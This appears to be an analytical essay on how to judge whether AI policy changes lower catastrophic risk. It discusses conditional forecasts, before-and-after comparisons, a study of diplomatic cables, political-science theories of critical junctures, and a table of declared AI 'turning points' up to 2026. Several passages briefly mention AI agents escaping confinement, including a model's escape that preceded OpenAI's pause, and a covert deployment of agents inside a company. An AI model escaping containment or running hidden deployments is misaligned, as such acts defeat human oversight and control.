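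### Asking forecasters about both futures

An analyst can ask forecasters directly for the chance of a catastrophe if a law passes and if it doesn't, instead of multiplying factors. Their estimates draw on everything they know, including about imitation and displacement. But a law that reduces the risk can appear to increase it, because governments tend to pass strict laws when things are already going badly.

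Suppose there is a 30% chance that evaluators find a covert deployment of agents inside an AI company by 2028, and that finding one would make both a law and a catastrophe more likely.

| Situation | Chance of the law | Risk with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert deployment found (30%) | 60% | 6% | 9% |
| None found (70%) | 10% | 2% | 2.5% |

The law reduces the risk in both rows. But a forecaster who averages over the rows will estimate the risk at 4.9% if the law passes and 3.5% if it doesn't, because in most of the worlds where it passes, somebody has found a covert deployment. Both forecasts are correct, but a reader who subtracts one from the other will wrongly conclude that the law increases the risk. To find the law's effect, the analyst has to compare the columns within each row. The law reduces the risk by 3 percentage points in the first row and 0.5 in the second,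 and the average, weighted by the probability of each row, is 1.25 points.

A better question would therefore hold other circumstances fixed, for example by comparing a world where a law passes by one vote with a world where it fails by one vote. The two worlds should otherwise be much alike.

The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees are a more systematic way to do this. Experts suggest events in the next few years that would change their minds about a distant outcome. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. The organisers arrange the most informative events in order of date, so each path through the tree is a sequence of events with its own forecast at the end. The table above is a small tree with four paths.

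To choose the events, the organisers need to measure how informative each one is. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker learned the answer first. Suppose legislators think the law is worth its costs only if it removes at least 2 points of risk. Knowing only the average of 1.25, they would reject it. If they could wait to learn whether evaluators find a covert deployment, they would pass the law if one was found. The law would then remove 3 points, for a gain of 3 − 2 = 1 point. This has a 30% chance of happening, so the information is worth 0.3 points. An event that would raise the law's expected effect only from 1.25 to 1.5 points would have no value by this measure, because the legislators would still reject the law. Researchers who want to improve a forecast rather than a particular decision can instead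 measure how far each answer is expected to move the forecast.

Trees have some of the weaknesses of any panel. Nobody can score forecasts for branches that never happen, so forecasters have less reason to take care over them. The number of branches also doubles with each yes-or-no event, so six events give 64 endings. Imprecision is a worse problem for judging policies. People whose answers shift by orders of magnitude with the wording of a question can't tell a risk of 5% from one of 4.97%, and that difference is the entire effect of the weak policy. For small effects it is better to ask forecasters about the factors, such as the chance that a rival copies a waiting period within a year. That question also resolves soon enough to score the forecasts.

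### Comparing before and after

Researchers can estimate added conduct and effectiveness from data instead of opinions by comparing conduct or incidents before and after a change, but the counts are usually small. Suppose AI agents escape confinement an average of five times a year across the industry, and a new rule halves the rate. The chance of two or fewer escapes in the following year is then about 54%, compared with 12% without the rule. So even a rule this effective produces a clearly better year only about half the time, and one good year doesn't prove that the rule worked.

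Developers and governments tend to act after an unusually bad year, which is usually followed by a more ordinary one whatever anybody does, so a change can look more effective than it was. Better monitoring creates the opposite bias. A developer that starts to look for escapes will find more of them, so its record will get worse even though its conduct has improved.

A comparison group of developers that didn't adopt the policy helps with the first problem. But the method assumes that the policy doesn't affect the comparison group, and imitation and displacement both violate that assumption. In the next example, two developers each had ten incidents a year before one of them adopted a policy. Without the policy, both would have stayed at ten.

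| Response of the rival | Adopter | Rival | True change in the total | Effect that the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies part of the policy | 10 to 6 | 10 to 8 | 6 fewer | 2 fewer |
| Takes on the abandoned risk | 10 to 6 | 10 to 14 | None | 8 fewer |

The comparison subtracts the rival's change from the adopter's, so it underrates a policy that others copy. It overrates a policy that only moves the danger elsewhere, because it counts the adopter's full reduction as a benefit and adds any increase at the rival. Adding up incidents across the whole industry would avoid these errors but would leave no comparison group.

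None of these studies can measure catastrophe itself. A 5% risk over ten years is about 0.5% a year. By the same rule that applies to clean test runs, it would take roughly 600 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that a policy had brought the annual risk below 0.5%.

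## Why single moments are overrated, and when one does matter

Showing whether a policy lowered the risk of catastrophe could take centuries of records, so people often judge a policy change by how important it seems when it happens. The philosopher Arthur Danto argued in 1965 that nobody can do this reliably. Even an "ideal chronicler" who knew everything that had happened up to the present couldn't tell which events historians will consider important, because that depends on what happens next. To recognize the importance of the storming of the Bastille in July 1789, a witness would have had to foresee the French Revolution and its effect on ideas about who has the right to rule. Yet people called the moon landing and the fall of the Berlin Wall historic when they happened, and still do.

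### Two million diplomatic cables

*Predicting history* (Risi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) tested Danto's argument on 1,952,029 cables that passed between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Most concerned routine business such as officials' travel. Decades later, government historians included 1,723 of the cables, or 0.09%, in the official record of American foreign policy for those years.

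To estimate how important each cable seemed at the time, the researchers scored 22 features of how the State Department handled it, such as its secrecy and whether it needed the president's attention. The score was somewhat informative, since eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned major events such as the Iranian Revolution. But the historians were only four percentage points more likely to select the highest-scoring cables than the lowest-scoring ones.

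The researchers also trained a machine-learning model on the cables from 1973 to 1978, including their full text. The table compares how the model and the importance score performed on the 1979 cables, 168 of which the historians selected.

| | Importance score | Machine-learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Cables flagged as important | 770 | 200 |
| Flagged cables that historians selected | 17 (2.2%) | 27 (13.5%) |
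| Selected cables that it missed | 151 | 141 |

Almost 98% of the score's flags were false alarms, and it still missed 90% of the cables the historians wanted. Its most confident mistakes were nearly all secret cables, often urgent ones. One of the cables the model ranked lowest was a short, unclassified message about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. Historians now see it as part of the history of gay rights.

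These figures probably make contemporary judgement look worse than it is. A diplomat can mark a cable urgent without expecting it to be historically important, and the historians had no reason to include every cable about the same event. Of the model's 173 false alarms, 83 concerned the same subjects as cables it had flagged correctly, and counting those as correct would raise its success rate from 13.5% to 55%. People may therefore be much better at recognising important events than important cables. The historians also chose documents that explain American policy and did not measure what each event caused, so the study can't show how often a declared turning point in AI policy is pivotal.

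### What rarity does to a good judge

The importance score did badly mainly because important cables are rare. It flagged 10% of the important cables (17 of 168) and 0.23% of the others (753 of 321,486). Important cables were therefore about 43 times as likely to be flagged as the others, which is impressive for a score based only on how officials handled the cables. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds that a cable is important by about 43. The next table shows what the same score would achieve if important cables were more common.

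| Share of cables that are important | Chance that a flagged cable is important |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,915 (the actual share in 1979) | 2.2% |

Major changes in AI policy are a more select group than diplomatic cables, so a larger share of them should matter. But commentators use "turning point" much more freely than diplomats used their top urgency markings. Suppose that 10 of 200 major policy changes are pivotal, and that commentators call 9 of those 10 a turning point, along with 38 of the other 190. Only 9 of the 47 changes they call turning points, or 19%, would be pivotal. Identifying the tenth pivotal change as well would raise that share to 21%. Halving the false alarms instead would raise it to 32%, so commentators would improve more by making the claim less often.

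On the sceptical group's baseline of 0.1%, no policy could pass a one-point threshold, so every declared turning point would be a false alarm.

### Why so many moments look decisive

In Scientific American's *Automating History's First Draft* (2019), Matthew Connelly, a historian who worked on the cables study, blames "a kind of narcissism of the present" for people overrating current events. People judge an event's importance partly by how easily it comes to mind, which favors the latest one. An Anthropic researcher's public resignation, Amodei's first essay, OpenAI's pause in training and the White House Accord all came in September 2026. Attention moved from each event to the next long before anyone could have observed the earlier one's effects.

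Hindsight makes the problem harder to notice. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the probabilities of possible outcomes of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow. Afterwards, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to outcomes they believed had happened. A commentator who remembers past predictions as more accurate than they were has little reason to make fewer of them.

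People also prefer stories with a single cause. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* explained the government's new interest in testing AI models with "What changed? Mythos", meaning Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that Mythos sped up work on AI policy that was already under way. Platformer also describes a public backlash against data centres that was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. Mythos may well have been the largest cause, but leaving out the others exaggerates how different things would have been without it.

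Many of the people who declare turning points benefit from doing so. A developer that presents a promise as historic gets credit before it has to act, and campaigners find it easier to raise money for a decisive moment than for another ordinary year. Editors want headlines that attract readers. TIME gave Perrigo (2026), *The AI Tipping Point*, a second, plainer title, *OpenAI and Anthropic Researchers Are Warning About AI Risks*, which describes the news but not its importance.

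Politicians and their allies use the same language to present a compromise as a victory. An early draft of President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI would have given the government 90 days to review new models, but the signed version allows up to 30. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser who had objected to the order, called the cut a "game changer" because, in his view, companies could now comply without delaying their releases. If he is right, the order changes companies' behavior less, which is a reason to expect a smaller effect.

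### Four theories of which moments matter

Political scientists have tried to explain why institutions change little for years and then change suddenly. Their theories are mostly about policy in general, but each suggests a test that an analyst can apply before the outcome is known.

Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect an outcome. Economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen for a while, powerful people can choose from more options, and their choice limits what others can do later. A juncture is critical only for a particular institution. The June order could be a critical juncture for testing cyber capabilities and make no difference to biosecurity.

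A critical juncture doesn't have to end in change. If leaders seriously considered an alternative and rejected it, the moment was still critical, and a researcher who studies only the moments that led to change will get a biased picture of what causes change. Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish a critical juncture from a tipping point, at which a cause that has built up over a long time crosses a threshold. If AI policy reached a tipping point in September 2026, the main cause was the build-up over the preceding years, not the events of that month.

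To compare rival claims about which moment was critical, they suggest a formula:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is how long the juncture lasts, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. For example, a three-month crisis might raise the chance that American developers will face compulsory inspections ten years later. The score is 2.1 if that chance rises from 10% to 80%, but 0.02 if it rises only to 12%.

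Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make people state what they are claiming, and don't expect anyone to calculate such scores. Analysts of catastrophic risk shouldn't copy all of it, because it gives higher scores when the outcome ends up nearly certain. A rise from 70% to 90% scores twice as much as a rise from 10% to 30%, although both add 20 percentage points and so matter equally to anyone who cares about the outcome. The useful test is to name a decision-maker who had at least two real options, and to explain why the choice will be hard to reverse.

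In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Baumgartner and Jones applied punctuated equilibrium, an idea from evolutionary biology, to policy. A small group of officials and companies often controls policy on an issue for years, helped by the issue's favourable public image. Large changes come when people start to see the issue differently and it moves to institutions that the group doesn't control. American nuclear power, for example, lost its image as a symbol of progress as critics took their case to new regulators, courts and state governments. The test is whether the issue has acquired both a new image and new decision-makers, because a new image alone may lead to speeches but no change in policy.

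*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and finds that these focusing events do more to change the agenda when organised groups are ready to use them. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or shows that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at nearly the same time. The breach of Hugging Face fits this definition well. To judge whether such an event will matter, an analyst can check whether an organised group is still pressing for a specific rule once news coverage fades.

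*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (Kingdon, 1984) describes policy windows, short periods when problems, proposed solutions and political conditions come together and make a major change likely. The three develop largely independently. Kingdon's test is to ask which of them is missing and when the window will close. After the Hugging Face breach, American officials had a visible problem and several proposals, but the president opposed broad restrictions. The Democrats' victories in November may partly supply the missing political conditions.

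Researchers developed these theories mainly by studying past changes. They know much less about how often a moment passes all four tests but leads to no change, so the tests are better at ruling out weak claims than at confirming strong ones.

### The record of declared turning points

The table applies the tests to seven moments that people presented as turning points for AI. The last two are too recent to judge.

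| Moment | What people claimed or hoped | What followed | What would probably have happened anyway | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Developers would stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | No leading developer paused | The same | Not pivotal: no government was ready to impose a pause |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | A landmark in cooperation on AI safety | More summits, the Seoul commitments and Britain's AI Security Institute | Britain already had the taskforce that became the institute | Small direct effect, more through what it started |
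| Executive Order 14110, October 2023, and its revocation | The most sweeping action yet against AI's risks, then the end of federal safety rules | The order lasted under 15 months, but the government's testing body survived | Leading developers had already promised outside testing | Neither was pivotal alone: both were easy to reverse |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | A defeat for oversight, or a rescue for innovation | A weaker law, SB 53, a year later | Without the veto, a stricter law, probably with lawsuits | A real choice with a partly lasting effect |
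| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | AI's future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" | The same administration set up reviews of AI models 16 months later | Trump had already revoked his predecessor's order | Not pivotal: it described existing policy |
| US executive order, June 2026 | A watershed and a game changer | The government finished its testing framework but kept it secret | Several developers had already agreed to give early access | Undecided, with a direct effect that is probably small |
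| TIME's "AI Tipping Point", September 2026 | Growing alarm in the industry might finally lead to action | OpenAI's pause, the Accord and Anthropic's delay | OpenAI would have paused after its model's escape | Undecided |

The most publicized part of a policy change can matter less than a related step that gets less attention. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, but government testing did not end. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced two days after Biden signed the order, survived the revocation. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and later changed its name again. In May 2026, 16 months after the revocation, Google, Microsoft and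 xAI agreed to give the institute early access to their models, Platformer reports.

The veto of SB 1047 is the best candidate for a critical juncture among the older cases. The bill had reached Governor Newsom's desk, and he could have signed it. It would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and SB 53 requires neither. California still regulated frontier developers, but a year later and with a weaker law. Whether the veto was pivotal for catastrophic risk depends on how well those duties would have worked, which is unknown because they never took effect.

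#### The order of June 2026

The June order is harder to judge, because there are good arguments on both sides. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* called it both inevitable and a "watershed moment". Those claims are compatible if a watershed is just a visible sign that things have changed, but they conflict if it means that the order made a large difference, because if the order was inevitable, something similar would have happened without it.

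Transformer argues that models as capable as Mythos force any government to respond. It is plausible that some response was inevitable, but its details were not. Officials had considered compulsory approval of new models, and Trump cancelled a signing in late May because he disliked parts of the text. He therefore had more than one real option, which meets half of Capoccia and Kelemen's test. The order fails the other half because he chose a mild option that the next president can revoke.

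The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Developers could use it to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

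The order does well on Baumgartner and Jones's test because it treats advanced AI as a security problem and gives part of the work to intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. Up to 30 days of early access could also help defenders fix flaws before attackers get a similar model, even if it doesn't delay the developer. But the order may not change companies' behavior much, since Google, Microsoft and xAI had already promised early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic had let the government test their models under earlier agreements.

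Later events do not look like the start of a steady move towards regulation. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the government's testing centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), wrote that the September Accord apparently went "in the other direction" from the June order, towards companies policing themselves.

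The supporters' best remaining argument is political. Transformer expected other Republicans to follow Trump, and Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed the need for regulation, was already urging Congress to address catastrophic risk. If Congress passes a law, the order may be part of the reason, but in early December 2026 it was too soon to tell.

### Missing the moments that matter

An analyst who responds to this record by dismissing every declared turning point will usually be right, but will miss the few that are real. The importance score in the cables study missed 151 of 168 important cables, and most of these had looked like ordinary business. Analysts of AI policy can similarly overlook small steps that others build on, slow changes, and changes that matter only because of what they make possible.

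#### Small steps that others follow

A small step can matter a lot if later decisions tend to copy earlier ones. Suppose two formats for reporting AI incidents each have one user, and each new company picks a format with a probability equal to that format's current share of users. If the first new company picks format A, two of three companies use it, and its expected long-run share rises from 50% to 67%. If 100 new companies have already joined and split evenly, and the next one picks A, the expected share rises only from 50% to 50.5%. The same decision had about 34 times the effect when it came first, though it would have seemed no more newsworthy.

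Capoccia and Kelemen warn that chance often doesn't settle political outcomes, because powerful people can impose a standard. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and chance decides which side of the road everyone ends up using, but in much of Europe, governments decided. Paris required traffic to keep right in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French practice to several other countries. So before calling a small step decisive, an analyst should check whether a government or a dominant company could easily override it.

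The classified test in the June order may be a step of this kind. It determines which models the government reviews, even though it seems like a technical detail, and later laws or purchasing rules could adopt the same threshold. But because the test is secret, it is harder for other countries or American states to copy. Anthropic's decision to let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews could also be such a step, particularly if other companies do the same.

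#### Slow changes

People also dismiss changes whose effects take years to build up. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% a year, or 4.9% over ten years. A dramatic emergency measure halves the annual risk for one year. A less dramatic one, such as training more safety inspectors, cuts the annual risk by 5% of its previous level every year for ten years.

| | Emergency measure | Slow measure |
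|---|---|---|
| Risk removed in the first year | 0.25 points | 0.025 points |
| Risk removed over ten years | 0.24 points | 1.1 points |

After one year, the emergency measure looks ten times as effective as the slow one. After ten years, the slow measure has removed almost five times as much risk and is pivotal by a one-point threshold, so an evaluation after one year ranks the two in the wrong order. But a government is more likely to cut a dull programme than to notice that it is working, and the slow measure keeps its advantage only if it lasts.

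#### What a change makes possible

Some policy changes have almost no effect on their own but prepare for a later change. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden write that the June order's voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* says the framework's force depends on whether Congress later ties the reviews to government purchasing or export rules.

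We can estimate how much preparation for a crisis matters. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a crisis that persuades Congress to make testing compulsory, and that compulsory testing would remove 0.3 points of risk a year. If the government already has trained staff and a working test, it can start testing 18 months earlier, which would remove 0.45 points if the crisis happens. The expected value of preparing is therefore 30% × 0.45, or about 0.14 points. That is below a one-point threshold for being pivotal, but more than most of the estimated direct effects of Anthropic's six-week delay.

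The estimate falls towards zero if the preparation exists only on paper. A testing centre without a permanent leader or published results may save Congress very little time. A voluntary framework can also make a compulsory one less likely, because opponents can argue that the problem is already solved. An analyst who claims that a change "opens the door" to something should name the later step, who would take it, and a date by which it should have happened, so that the claim can be proved wrong.

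#### A watch list

An analyst can also track moments that might matter without declaring that they do. When Risi and colleagues tuned their model for this purpose, it discarded 96% of the cables but kept 80% of those the historians had chosen, Scientific American reports. At those rates, a list drawn from the 1979 cables would contain about 12,900, including 134 of the 168 important ones. Although 99% of the list would be false alarms, a historian using it could skip more than 300,000 other cables.

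A watch list for AI policy could work similarly. It might include every new testing body, every change in who approves a release and every definition that a later law could borrow. Listing a change would mean only that somebody should look at it again in a year. Having people with different backgrounds make the list should help, since they may notice different things. The importance score and the model had only three correctly flagged cables in common, so together they found 41 important cables, compared with 27 for the model alone.

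### Saying how much a change matters

Calling a change a "turning point" implies claims about how large it is, how long it lasts and what would have happened without it. A writer who isn't ready to defend those claims can usually say something more precise. The table gives examples, from claims that overstate a change to claims that understate one.

| Tempting wording | More accurate wording |
|---|---|
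| "The June order is a watershed for AI regulation." | "Developers may now give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. Several had already agreed to give access, so the direct effect is probably small. It would grow if Congress made access compulsory." |
| "September 2026 was AI's tipping point." | "Warnings from researchers, a pause in training and a voluntary accord came in the same month. It is too early to tell whether the accord will change what developers do." |
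| "The veto of SB 1047 made no difference, because SB 53 passed." | "The veto delayed California's law by a year and cost it outside audits. Nobody knows how much risk the audits would have removed." |
| "Anthropic made a minor update to its policy." | "An outside trust can now request a review of Anthropic's risk reports. This could matter if the trust uses the power." |

"First" is often a safer word than "historic" because readers can check whether it's true. Mythos will always be the first model to have completed the AI Security Institute's simulated attack, whatever its effect on the world turns out to be. But being first doesn't make an event important, so a writer who uses the word to suggest importance has to argue for that separately.

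A probability is useful when the evidence is mixed. A writer who says "I think there is a 10% chance that this law removes more than one percentage point of risk over ten years" takes the law seriously without calling it pivotal, and readers who disagree can say whether they object to the 10%, the one point or the ten years. The writer should also say what would change the estimate, such as a company holding back a model because of the law. The writer can then check later whether those signs appeared, even though no one can observe the law's effect on catastrophic risk.
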